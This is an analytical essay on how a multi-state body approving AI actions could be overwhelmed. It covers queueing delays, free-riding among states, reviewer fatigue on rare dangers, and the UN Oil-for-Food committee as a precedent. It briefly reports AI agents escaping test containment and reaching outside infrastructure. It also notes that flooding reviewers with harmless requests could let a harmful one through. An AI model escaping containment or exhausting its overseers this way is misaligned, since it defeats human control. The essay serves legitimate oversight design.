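# Approval overload in multi-state oversight of AI: backlogs, alert fatigue and rubber-stamping

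## What a multi-state approval body for AI would do, and how many requests it would get

A multi-state approval body for artificial intelligence would be a committee of states whose consent an AI system would need before taking certain actions. No such body exists. The argument for creating one is that a company or government with sole control of a very capable AI system could use it against everyone else, and requiring joint consent would make that harder.

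At present, companies make these decisions within any limits their own governments set. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days. Other governments had no forum to vote on that.

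A multi-state approval body for AI would have a capacity problem. AI systems work quickly and companies run them in large numbers, while the officials who would read their requests are fewer and slower. If requests arrive faster than members can examine them, the requests wait, or members start approving out of habit or hand the reading to another AI. Hospitals, sanctions committees, export-control offices and software firms have all had some version of this problem, and most of the evidence on it comes from their records.

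### The nearest proposals

The most detailed design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought, a research organisation, would have a coalition of democratic states build it together, in an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran an early global satellite network. Hence the working name, "Intelsat for AGI". The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries on which the chip supply chain depends: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. (The note is work in progress, and its author expects to be wrong about many of the specifics.)

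A board of governors would run the organisation, with a seat for every country that has put in more than 1% of the investment. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would get 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy non-voting shares. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

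Major decisions have a stricter rule, though Forethought gives two versions of it. The main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block a decision. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that version, the other founders, with their 15%, could not block a decision by themselves. If companies bought all the shares on sale, and votes were counted only over shares that states hold, the American share would be about 67.5%, enough to pass major decisions alone. These details affect how carefully states review files, because a state whose vote cannot change the result has little reason to spend staff time on them.

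The major decisions that Forethought would put to a vote include which company gets the development contract, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numerical parameters that let others run it), whether a country is in good standing, and how to enforce the treaty. Members would also need the organisation's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations). These are all decisions about AI systems, not about whether a system may take a particular action, and they would come up perhaps a few dozen times a year. That figure is a guess, but the board would have trouble keeping up only if the true number were many times higher.

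Governments have so far asked for less. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries 22 signatures, from twenty states and the European Commission. (Frontier models are the most capable of their time.) The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) noted a day after the launch, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. By the end of October more than thirty political leaders backed the statement, according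 to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr.

The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. Most relevant here, they want UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Convening states is much weaker than requiring their consent, because nobody has to wait for the meeting before going ahead. The statement also creates no agency, names no thresholds and binds no one, as the Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

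France, absent in September, published its own text on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits participants to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and lists the September statement among the work it builds on. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* lists ideas that other governments brought to the General Assembly: global principles from the United Kingdom, a UN convention from Türkiye, a framework convention from Singapore, and mandatory testing and incident reporting from Germany and Singapore.

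Researchers have proposed other kinds of institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes four: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a collaborative to spread access to the technology, and a joint safety research project. Robinson, Segerie and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want a group of states they call "bridge powers" to develop frontier models together. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy such models. Verification and audits check conduct against a rule, often after the event. Requiring consent in advance goes further and creates a queue of requests waiting for a decision.

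### How an AI system could answer to several states

One item on Forethought's list of major decisions comes close to the idea of an AI that answers to a group of states. Forethought would have the board agree on constraints for the model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave and whose instructions it should prioritize. One example of a constraint is that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person.

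A small extension of this idea would be a spec that puts the joint consent of states at the top, although neither Forethought nor the signatories of the September statement propose it. Such a spec would rank decisions of the approval body first, then instructions from the project's managers, then those from ordinary users. A decision of the whole body would outrank an order from any one member government, even the one on whose territory the computers are located. The developer would then train the model to follow this ranking. The model would carry on with routine work, stop when an action falls into a class that the states have reserved for themselves, and treat one government's approval as insufficient.

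The AI would also need a way to tell real consent from a forgery. Forethought has a mechanism that could be adapted for this. It would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them until two-thirds of the founders agreed. A digital signature could work in the same way. Each member would hold one part of the key, and the group could produce a valid signature only after enough members had contributed their parts.

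Training alone is a weak guarantee. The September signatories mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Biometric Update recounts one such case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a July evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A careful designer would therefore add a technical gate that withholds the passwords, keys or network routes needed for a reserved action until the body signs its approval. An AI that misjudged its instructions would then still be unable to take the action without approval.

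But the gate only covers actions that somebody thought to list. For everything else, the AI has to judge whether an action is consequential enough to send upwards, and that judgement largely determines how many requests the states receive. If a developer penalises missed requests much more heavily than needless ones in training, the model will request approval for nearly everything. If the penalties are reversed, the states will receive fewer requests but will also be less likely to hear about an action they would have refused.

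### One request from start to finish

Suppose an AI agent (a running copy of a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) maintains software for electricity grids. It finds a flaw that an attacker could use to cut the power, and it has a fix ready for live control systems in four countries. The fix will probably work, but if it goes wrong it could black out a region.

Live grid control is on the reserved list, so the agent stops and writes a request that describes the flaw, the proposed change, how to undo it, and the risk of waiting. This is an escalation, in which an AI system pauses an action to ask someone with authority for permission.

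The request goes to the body's secretariat, its permanent staff. They log it, check that the technical material is complete and send back any questions. A staff engineer may need a day to work through an answer that the agent produced in seconds. The secretariat then writes a summary and circulates it to the members. Many delegates will read only the summary, so staff without a vote will already have done some of the real examination.

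Each delegation forwards the file to its capital, where the foreign ministry will want the views of the energy ministry and the national cybersecurity agency. If those two disagree, someone more senior has to decide. With nine founding members, as in Forethought's version, and three offices reading in each, a request has to pass through 27 offices, and the slowest capital may hold up all the others. Each capital eventually instructs its delegate to approve the request, refuse it, or ask for more time.

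The members then vote, and in Forethought's design their votes are weighted. A body that works by consensus would not count votes, and any one member could place a hold, an objection that stops the request until that member withdraws it. If the request passes, the body ratifies it, and the signature releases the credentials the agent needs. Before acting, the agent still has to check that the approved fix fits the software now in use. If the grid operators have updated their systems in the meantime, the agent may have to submit a new request.

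### Thirty thousand requests a day

No such body exists, so there is no record of its workload, and any estimate has to multiply a number of agents by an assumed request rate. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal platform. If each agent sent one request a day, a rate chosen only for simplicity, the body would receive 30,000 requests a day, or about 21 a minute around the clock.

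If a reader in each member state also spends ten minutes on each request, which is short for a change to a power grid, each state would need 5,000 hours to read one day's requests. That is 625 people working eight-hour days, or 5,625 across the nine founders if each wants its own opinion. The request rate is the weakest number in this estimate, so it is worth trying other values.

| Each agent sends one request | Requests a day | Full-time readers per member state |
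|---|---|---|
| a day | 30,000 | 625 |
| a month | 1,000 | 21 |
| a year | 82 | 2 |

A small office in each capital could handle the reading at the volume in the bottom row. But a committee that discussed each request for an hour, eight hours a day, would get through only eight a day, and at that pace each of the 30,000 agents could make a request about once in ten years.

The estimate could be too low or too high. It could be too low because it covers one platform at one company, while a treaty would presumably reach every large developer. It also treats 30,000 agents at a given moment as 30,000 agents a day, when many of them probably finish within hours and are replaced by others. It could be too high because these agents do in-house work, and states presumably wouldn't want to vote on most of it. A body that reserved only a few kinds of action for a vote, and sorted the rest into tiers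 with lighter review, might get requests from very few of them. The figure best fits a body that reviews individual actions and requires approval for many kinds of them. A board like Forethought's, which votes on models and training runs, would have little or no overload.

The first possible result of overload is delay. A body's backlog is the set of requests it has received but not yet decided, and it grows whenever more requests arrive than the body decides. If a request to fix a security flaw in a power grid waits a month, attackers have another month to use the flaw. Such delays give whoever runs the AI a strong reason to lobby for exemptions, or to describe actions in ways that avoid the need for approval.

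The second is reflexive approval. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to each warning as warnings multiply, most of them needing no action. A delegate who has read four hundred harmless requests this week will probably read the next one faster. In the extreme, this becomes rubber-stamping, which is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal. A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because a body that receives almost only sound requests should approve almost all of them. The test is whether the body would have treated a bad request differently.

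The third is delegated review, in which a secretariat, an auditor or another AI model examines requests for the states that hold the authority. Some delegation is unavoidable, and the secretariat's summary is already a mild form of it. At 30,000 requests a day, an AI reviewer is the obvious choice because it can read as fast as the agents write. But the states would then depend on a model to find the requests they would have refused, and a model from the same developer as the agents could well have the same blind spots.

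## How request volume produces delay and careless approval

An approval body can fall behind even when it has enough staff, on average, to decide every request. Suppose it can decide 20 requests a day. If 15 arrive on Monday and 24 on Tuesday, the average is within capacity, but four requests still wait overnight on Tuesday because the staff could not use Monday's spare time on Tuesday's requests. The closer the average is to capacity, the less spare time the staff have to clear the backlog.

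Queueing theory has a simple formula for this. It applies to an office that takes requests one at a time, when they arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution (most are short, a few are very long). The mean time from arrival to decision is then:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are daily rates, and the result is in days. With a capacity of 20 a day, the formula gives these figures:

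| Arrivals a day | Mean time to a decision | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 days | 1 |
| 18 | 0.5 days | 9 |
| 19 | 1 day | 19 |
| 19.9 | 10 days | 199 |
| 25 | no stable average | grows by 5 a day |

When arrivals rise from 18 to 19.9 a day, an increase of about a tenth, the long-run average wait becomes twenty times as long. A body that started with no backlog and received 19.9 requests a day would take years to reach the ten-day average, so its early waits would understate later delays.

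At 25 arrivals a day, the backlog keeps growing. After a year it holds 1,825 requests, and a new one waits about three months. If the body then hired enough staff to handle 26 a day, the backlog would shrink by only one request a day and take five years to clear.

AI agents would probably produce worse bursts of requests than the formula allows for, because many copies of one model can run into the same problem on the same day. If 200 of them ask to fix the same software flaw, a body that receives 18 other requests a day and can review 20 needs 100 days to clear the backlog, unless the secretariat notices the duplicates and merges them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

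The body could also take urgent requests first, but the rest would then wait longer, and every developer would have a reason to call its requests urgent.

### Waiting for fifteen capitals

The formula models the body as a single office. In practice, each member state examines the request, and a body that works by consensus has to wait for the last state to finish.

Suppose 15 states start reading at the same time and each takes two days on average, again with exponential times. The first answer arrives after about three hours, because one of the 15 is likely to finish early. Later answers come further apart as fewer states remain, and waiting for the last state adds two days on average. The expected total is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15), or about 6.6 days. The body therefore takes more than three times as long as its average member, even though no member is unusually slow.

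The voting rule makes a large difference. If ten approvals out of 15 are enough, the average wait drops to about 2.1 days. Both figures assume that the states' delays are unrelated. If an unclear request delays all the states together, the slowest will lag the others by less.

Requiring consensus also limits the whole body to the pace of its least-staffed member. If one state's staff can read only 15 requests a day and 18 arrive, the backlog grows by three a day, however quickly the other 14 states work.

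Objections add up in a similar way. If each of 15 states independently objects to 1% of requests, the chance that nobody objects to a given request is 0.99^15, or about 86%. Under consensus, the other 14% of requests are stuck until every objecting state withdraws its hold. At a 5% objection rate, more than half are stuck. If the states all objected to the same requests, only 1% would be stuck in the first case and 5% in the second. But states have different rivals and different industries to protect, so I expect many of their objections not to overlap.

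A rule that requires ten approvals out of 15 removes nearly all of these blocks, since six states would have to object to the same request to block it. But a state that spotted a real danger could not stop the request without persuading five others.

### Why more approvers can mean less reading

If fifteen states each read a random 10% of requests and approve the rest unread, about a fifth of requests will be approved without any state having read them (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21). Together the states do enough reading to cover every request one and a half times, but much of it is duplicated because several states read the same requests.

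Member states may also have little incentive to read more. Each state pays for its own staff's reading time, but when it catches a dangerous request, it protects the other members too. Each state therefore gains if another does the reading. Game theorists study this form of free-riding as the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose, for example, that when no state reads a request, the average harm to each state is five times the burden of reading it. A state that was the only approver would read everything. With two states, each can skip some requests in the hope that the other reads them. If neither knows what the other will do, they settle at the point where a state does equally well on average by reading or skipping, which happens when each skips a fifth of the requests. Both then skip the same request 4% of the time.

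With 15 states, the same reasoning leads each state to skip about 89% of requests, so about 18% of all requests are read by nobody. Adding 13 approvers has made it more than four times as likely that a request goes unread. This result is close to the simpler calculation above, so delegates don't have to be unusually lazy to read only 10% of requests.

Another stable outcome is that one state reads every request and the others rely on it. That state would probably be the one with the largest staff or the most to lose. This saves effort, but the others then defer to a single government's judgement, which joint consent was supposed to prevent.

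The example assumes that one reader always catches the danger, and it leaves out distrust. A state that suspects another member of trying to get a harmful action approved, or that is looking for commercial secrets, has its own reason to read the file. Free-riding is therefore likely to be worst on dull technical requests that involve no rivalry, and these could well be most requests.

The body could assign each request to named readers. With the same total effort, the 15 states could read every request once and half of them a second time. It would then be clear who was responsible for missing a danger, though each state would have to accept the other states' readings.

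### When nearly every request is harmless

If the AI works roughly as its developers intend, few of its requests will deserve refusal. When that share, called the base rate, is very low, even a good filter produces mostly false alarms.

If ten out of 10,000 requests are dangerous, an automated filter that catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag nine dangerous requests and about 500 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its flags will be right, even though the filter is fairly accurate on each kind of request, because there are 999 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

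The filter is still useful, because delegates read about 509 requests instead of 10,000, and those include nine of the ten dangerous ones. The tenth passes without anyone reading it. The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the flagged requests to be dangerous, without missing any more dangerous ones.

The filter greatly shortens the queue, but a delegate still sees about 55 false alarms for every real danger. Experiments can show how well people read requests in those conditions.

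### Experiments on rare targets

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes a laboratory version of airport baggage screening. Twelve paid observers looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. Each saw 200 images with a tool in 50% of them, 200 with a tool in 10%, and 2,000 with a tool in 1%. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images had one, and 30% when 1% did. In a second experiment, observers missed 11% of targets that appeared in 44% of images, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%.

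If delegates missed 30% of the dangerous requests in the filtered pile above, where just under 2% are dangerous, the body would catch about six of the original ten. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the 30% miss rate comes from people looking briefly at pictures.

Researchers have mainly disagreed about why people miss rare targets. Two years after the original experiments, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the task with 20 young adults in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Observers without that key missed 10% of tools when half of the displays contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. Observers with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%, respectively. Many had evidently seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

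Each group had only ten people, and the corrected miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, so I wouldn't read this as proof that rarity has no effect once people can correct themselves. The explanation also fits fast work better than slow work. Participants answered in less than three seconds on average, while radiologists, as Fleck and Mitroff point out, typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. A delegate who spends ten minutes on a file is unlikely to approve it by clicking the wrong button, but one who clicks through 50 summaries in a morning might. A short pause between approval and the release of the agent's credentials would give that delegate time to take the approval back.

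Later work supports the basic effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity (how well people can tell a target from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence people want before they report a target). When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals shifted about as much as novices.

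For an approval body, this would mean that a delegate could fully understand a request and still wrongly approve it. A detail that would have led to a refusal in the first week may no longer seem like enough reason to refuse after 400 harmless files.

The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. They also found a stronger shift when observers learned after each image whether they had been right. Many real screeners don't get that feedback, so the problem may be smaller outside the laboratory. Delegates would probably also get little feedback, at least about requests they refused.

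Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast-screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press summary. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained airport staff also miss rare targets.

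The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

In the examples above, one request in 1,000 is dangerous, which is rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. The closest evidence comes from *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a game where they look for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have less at stake than a diplomat, so the numbers may not carry over. But the result suggests a delegate who often refuses one familiar kind of request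 could still miss an unfamiliar kind.

Drifting attention may be part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attribute misses of the rarer targets mainly to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, shorter shifts and more varied work might help more than instructions to be careful.

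Researchers have had trouble finding a way to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts by Wolfe's group, which included making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Of these, only short bursts in which targets were common and observers learned whether they had been right improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Searching in pairs did not help, which is discouraging for a body that relies on many approvers, although two people sharing a screen are a poor model of separate ministries.

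An approval body could copy the bursts by planting fake dangerous requests among the real ones. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners detected no more cancers with planted test cases than when two people screened the images. Having a second person review requests independently may therefore work as well, provided that person actually reads them.

Software prompts can also make reviewers miss problems. In a study by Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), people searched mammograms with a program that marked suspicious areas. Participants missed fewer cancers when the program marked the right place and more when it marked the wrong place. A delegate who trusts the filter's explanation of a flag could likewise overlook a danger elsewhere in the same request.

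### A model of a tiring reviewer

In these experiments the number of dangerous items is fixed and the observer has to find them. An approval body could partly control what reaches its reviewers by telling the AI to escalate more or less. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates that choice for a person who approves the actions of a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs software. A program called a guard scores each action for risk, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the others.

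Turan, an independent researcher, assumes that the person catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. The formula for reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, is:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the number the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the person catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. The share caught falls to half by the 50th review and stays at one in five from the 65th onwards.

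Turan ran this on 125 actions, many chosen to be hard to judge, and varied how many the guard escalated. A dangerous action could get through because the guard never escalated it or because a tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share to escalate | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
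| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything did worse than escalating 64–72% of actions. Each harmless action the guard sends to the reviewer uses up some of the attention needed for a dangerous one later. Someone who wanted a harmful request approved could exploit this by flooding reviewers with harmless ones first.

This result comes from a simulation and follows from its assumption that reviewers get worse with every extra request. Under that assumption, there will usually be a point at which more requests do more harm than good. Turan acknowledges this and doesn't claim the idea is new. Turan did not fit the formula to data from real reviewers, although other researchers have measured a decline in performance among people who approve coding agents' actions, and clinicians are known to override many medication alerts. The formula also doesn't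 let reviewers recover, even after a night's sleep.

The figure of 64–72% shouldn't guide an approval body in any case, because by Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions, or about two-thirds, needed human approval or should have been blocked outright. Where one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the best share to escalate would probably be far lower, but only if the guard could pick out the dangerous ones. Turan's guard could not do that well, since it had to escalate almost all of the safe actions to catch every dangerous one in the set.

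## The UN committee that approved Iraq's import contracts, 1996–2003

From 1996 to 2003, a committee of fifteen states reviewed Iraq's import contracts, and any member could stop a contract. The committee is probably the closest precedent for a multi-state approval body for AI, because its members ruled on thousands of individual transactions under the kind of consensus rule used in the fifteen-state examples above.

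In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 661, which banned nearly all trade with Iraq and created a committee to supervise the ban. All fifteen Council members sat on the 661 Committee, as it became known. Five were permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and ten were elected for two-year terms. In its early years the committee mostly handled requests for exceptions, such as shipments of donated goods.

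The Oil-for-Food Programme, which started in December 1996, gave the 661 Committee far more work. Iraq could now sell oil if the buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and could spend the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Iraq chose the suppliers, but the committee had to approve the contracts.

Allegations of corruption multiplied after the US-led invasion of 2003, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed the Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Most of the evidence about how the 661 Committee worked comes from the inquiry's 2005 report, *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme*. The inquiry's investigators conducted more than 1,100 interviews and obtained files from Iraqi ministries.

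At its second meeting, the 661 Committee had decided to act only by consensus. That was stricter than the rule in the Security Council, where nine votes out of fifteen are enough if no permanent member votes against. The minutes record no reason for the choice.

For contracts, the members used a no-objection procedure, a form of approval by default in which a request passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Members had two days to object to a contract for food or medicine and seven days for other goods. A state that didn't object was counted as consenting, even if it had never opened the file. The UN board for carbon credits later used a similar procedure.

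### From supplier to approval

In 2001, a contract for desktop and laptop computers went through this procedure. Like every contract in the programme, it had to fit a purchasing plan that Iraq drew up with the UN about every six months. Iraq negotiated each contract with a supplier, which then applied for approval through its own country's mission to the UN.

The application went to the Office of the Iraq Programme, the part of the UN secretariat that ran Oil-for-Food. Staff there checked the paperwork and gave the application a number, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee. A customs expert on loan from a national government then compared the goods and quantities with the plan and looked at the price and terms. If something was missing or odd, the office wrote to the mission, the mission wrote to the supplier, and the application waited for a reply.

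Once the office was satisfied, it circulated the application to the 661 Committee with a short customs report, and the two- or seven-day period for objections began. If nobody objected, the supplier could ship the goods. After inspectors confirmed delivery into Iraq, the UN paid the supplier from the oil account.

A member that objected could block the contract permanently or place it on hold. A member placing a hold would often tell the office what it wanted to know, and the office would send the question to the supplier through the mission. The two- and seven-day limits did not apply to holds, which had no deadline. In February 1998 Annan urged members to explain their holds in writing within 24 hours. In October 2001 the office was still keeping a list of applications on which it had waited more than 75 days for the objecting state to respond.

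One member placed a hold on the computers, apparently because they might have had a military use. In mid-October 2001 the customs report to members put the prices at about twice normal market value. The office's record of holds for the same week lists the computers as released, because the UN had revised its list of items with possible military uses. The supplier delivered the computers and the programme paid for them, although the review had not dealt with the price.

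### The growth of held contracts

The number of contracts in each six-month phase rose from several hundred at the start of the programme to nearly 4,000 by the first half of 2000. In February 1998, the Security Council raised the limit on oil sales from $2 billion to about $5.3 billion a phase. Iraq's purchases also expanded beyond food and medicine to electricity, telecommunications and housing, where contracts often included installation and training.

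The first phase's contracts covered 8,571 separate items, while those for the second half of 2000 covered 184,647, or about 1,400 per working day if spread evenly over the six months. The office had fifteen customs experts in 2003 and probably no more in 2000, so each would have had about five minutes per item. The actual pace was less even because suppliers often applied long after a phase had begun.

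Benon Sevan, the director of the office, counted the applications near the end of that phase. Sevan (2000), in his *Introductory statement* to the Security Council, gave these totals for the main part of the programme, which covered central and southern Iraq:

| Position on 30 November 2000 | Applications | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Received since December 1996 | 13,038 | $20.95 billion |
| Approved | 10,183 | $16.96 billion |
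| On hold | 1,374 | $2.52 billion |
| Incomplete or in breach of the rules | 253 | $0.89 billion |
| Arrived in November and still in processing | 123 | $0.38 billion |

(About 1,100 applications, of fairly low total value, do not appear in this breakdown.)

Only 123 applications were waiting for the office to process them, while 1,374 were on hold. Most of the backlog therefore consisted of contracts to which a member had objected, so hiring more secretariat staff would have done little to reduce it.

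Holds also grew, even though a campaign by Sevan's office in the spring of 2000 had freed $608 million of goods in two months. The value on hold rose from less than $1.34 billion in mid-June 2000 to $2.52 billion at the end of November, or from 11% to 15% of the value of all applications circulated to the 661 Committee. It reached $3.7 billion at one point in 2001.

Officials estimated that the United States placed about 90% of the holds and the United Kingdom about 10%. The Netherlands, Norway and Syria never placed one while they were members. The previous section's calculation, in which each of fifteen states objected now and then, was too simple for this case. About a tenth of all applications were on hold because two states objected often. If ten approvals out of fifteen had been enough, these two could not have held any application unless other states had joined them.

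The same two governments, the United States and Britain, did most of the reading. The US mission sent every application to Washington, where the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies examined it. Britain's customs service, export-control department and Ministry of Defence took part in its reviews. Germany and Japan also reviewed contracts closely when they were members. Most other members relied on the Americans and the British to find dangerous goods, and France's ambassador later wrote that only those two had asked for, and received, the complete contracts.

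This resembles the outcome in which one state reads everything and the others do not, although here it arose without much trust. France, Russia and China regularly criticized the holds, and a Dutch official suspected that the United States was using them to bring about regime change. A Portuguese official, more charitably, said the two governments dominated because they were the only members with the resources to screen the contracts.

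### What members objected to, and what the holds delayed

Most holds concerned dual-use goods, which are civilian goods that could also help Iraq build weapons. The United States also held contracts when it suspected that the supplier was a front for the Iraqi government, when the technical description was too thin, or when its officials needed more time to read long documents. The need for more reading time is the clearest sign that members were overloaded, but the inquiry does not say what share of holds it caused.

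An American official conceded that the United States defined dual use more broadly than other members did. UN experts sometimes disagreed with the American view. At the end of November 2000, 193 applications worth $380 million were on hold even though those experts thought the goods did not belong on the UN's list of sensitive items. The consensus rule provided no way to settle such disputes, so the objecting state's view prevailed for as long as it maintained the hold.

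A hold could delay much more than the goods named in the contract. Sevan complained about holds on trucks, which Iraq needed to distribute supplies of every kind, so approved food could be stuck without transport. The same problem affects any system made of several parts, since an approved turbine generates no electricity while its control unit is on hold. In November 2000, 45% of telecommunications applications by value were on hold, as were 34% of those for electricity and about a fifth each in agriculture, education, oil, and water and sanitation.

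Holds on oil equipment were a special case because oil exports paid for all the other imports. Iraq had submitted 3,144 applications for spare parts and equipment for its oil industry, and committee members had placed 554 of them on hold. If the held items would have raised exports, the holds also reduced the money for food and medicine.

Some of the delays arose outside the 661 Committee. Five days before the phase ended, Sevan's office had received only 865 applications for it, covering about 40% of the budget. Another 302 approved applications, worth $607 million, were waiting for Iraq's central bank to act. Suppliers were also often slow to answer questions.

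Some small changes to the procedure helped. On 20 October 2000, the members allowed the secretariat to correct obvious technical errors itself. This and other measures inside the office helped cut the number of incomplete or non-compliant applications from 434 to 253 in about two months. The members also approved or released 554 applications, worth about $1 billion, on condition that UN observers in Iraq would check how the goods were used. Members that were unsure about a contract could therefore ask for these checks instead of refusing it.

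### The green list and the Goods Review List

Until the end of 1999, every contract had to go to the 661 Committee. That December, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1284, which let the secretariat approve goods on a "green list" by itself. The secretariat proposed lists of items with no foreseeable military use, sector by sector, and the committee's members approved the lists. When a contract contained only listed goods, the Office of the Iraq Programme checked and approved it, then notified the members, who could no longer stop it but could object to similar contracts in future.

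This made the green list a pre-authorized category, meaning a class of actions approved once, in advance, so that individual actions within it need no request. Later UN sanctions have used the same idea more broadly, through standing exemptions for humanitarian work.

By the end of November 2000, the office had passed 1,344 applications worth $2.89 billion in this way or under a related rule for oil equipment. The 661 Committee still reviewed most contracts, and the value of goods on hold had nearly doubled since June. The green list covered goods that everyone already agreed were harmless, such as food, so members had probably held few of those contracts before. Removing these contracts from review gave members less to read, but they still had to review the disputed ones.

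Agreeing on a list could also be slow. The office submitted a list of oil equipment on 8 August 2000, and the members approved it on 1 December, four days before the phase ended. No contracts from that phase had gone through under the list, though Iraq had submitted very few.

The second reform reversed the rule by naming the items that did need the members' approval. The Security Council adopted this list, the Goods Review List, in May 2002 through Resolution 1409. The office registered each contract and sent it to the UN's weapons inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose specialists compared the goods with the list. If they found no listed items, the office approved the contract and notified the members. Otherwise, the contract went to the 661 Committee.

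| Period | Contracts the 661 Committee had to review | Its share of all contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–1999 | All | 100% |
| 2000 to May 2002 | Those with any goods off the green list | A majority |
| From May 2002 | Those with goods on the Goods Review List | A small minority |

The new rule also applied to part of the old backlog. The office had to reprocess many held contracts, and a large number of the holds were lifted. This was possible because the members had settled the argument about military use for whole classes of goods, instead of arguing about it for each contract.

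The green list sent goods that nobody had foreseen to the members for review, while the Goods Review List let them pass. The second kind of list reduces the workload much more, but it also depends much more on the foresight of whoever writes it, as does the technical gate on an AI system's reserved actions.

Both lists also sorted contracts only by the type of goods. One contract for fogging machines, which spray insecticide, was on hold when the rules changed. British officials had told the office in April 2001 that the contract's payment terms might hide an illegal payment to Iraq, and the office had noted that the price was high. In November 2002 the office approved the contract because fogging machines were not on the Goods Review List. The inquiry did not list it among the contracts with evidence of an illegal payment, but the new procedure did not require the office to check for one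 before approving the contract.

### Inflated prices and kickbacks

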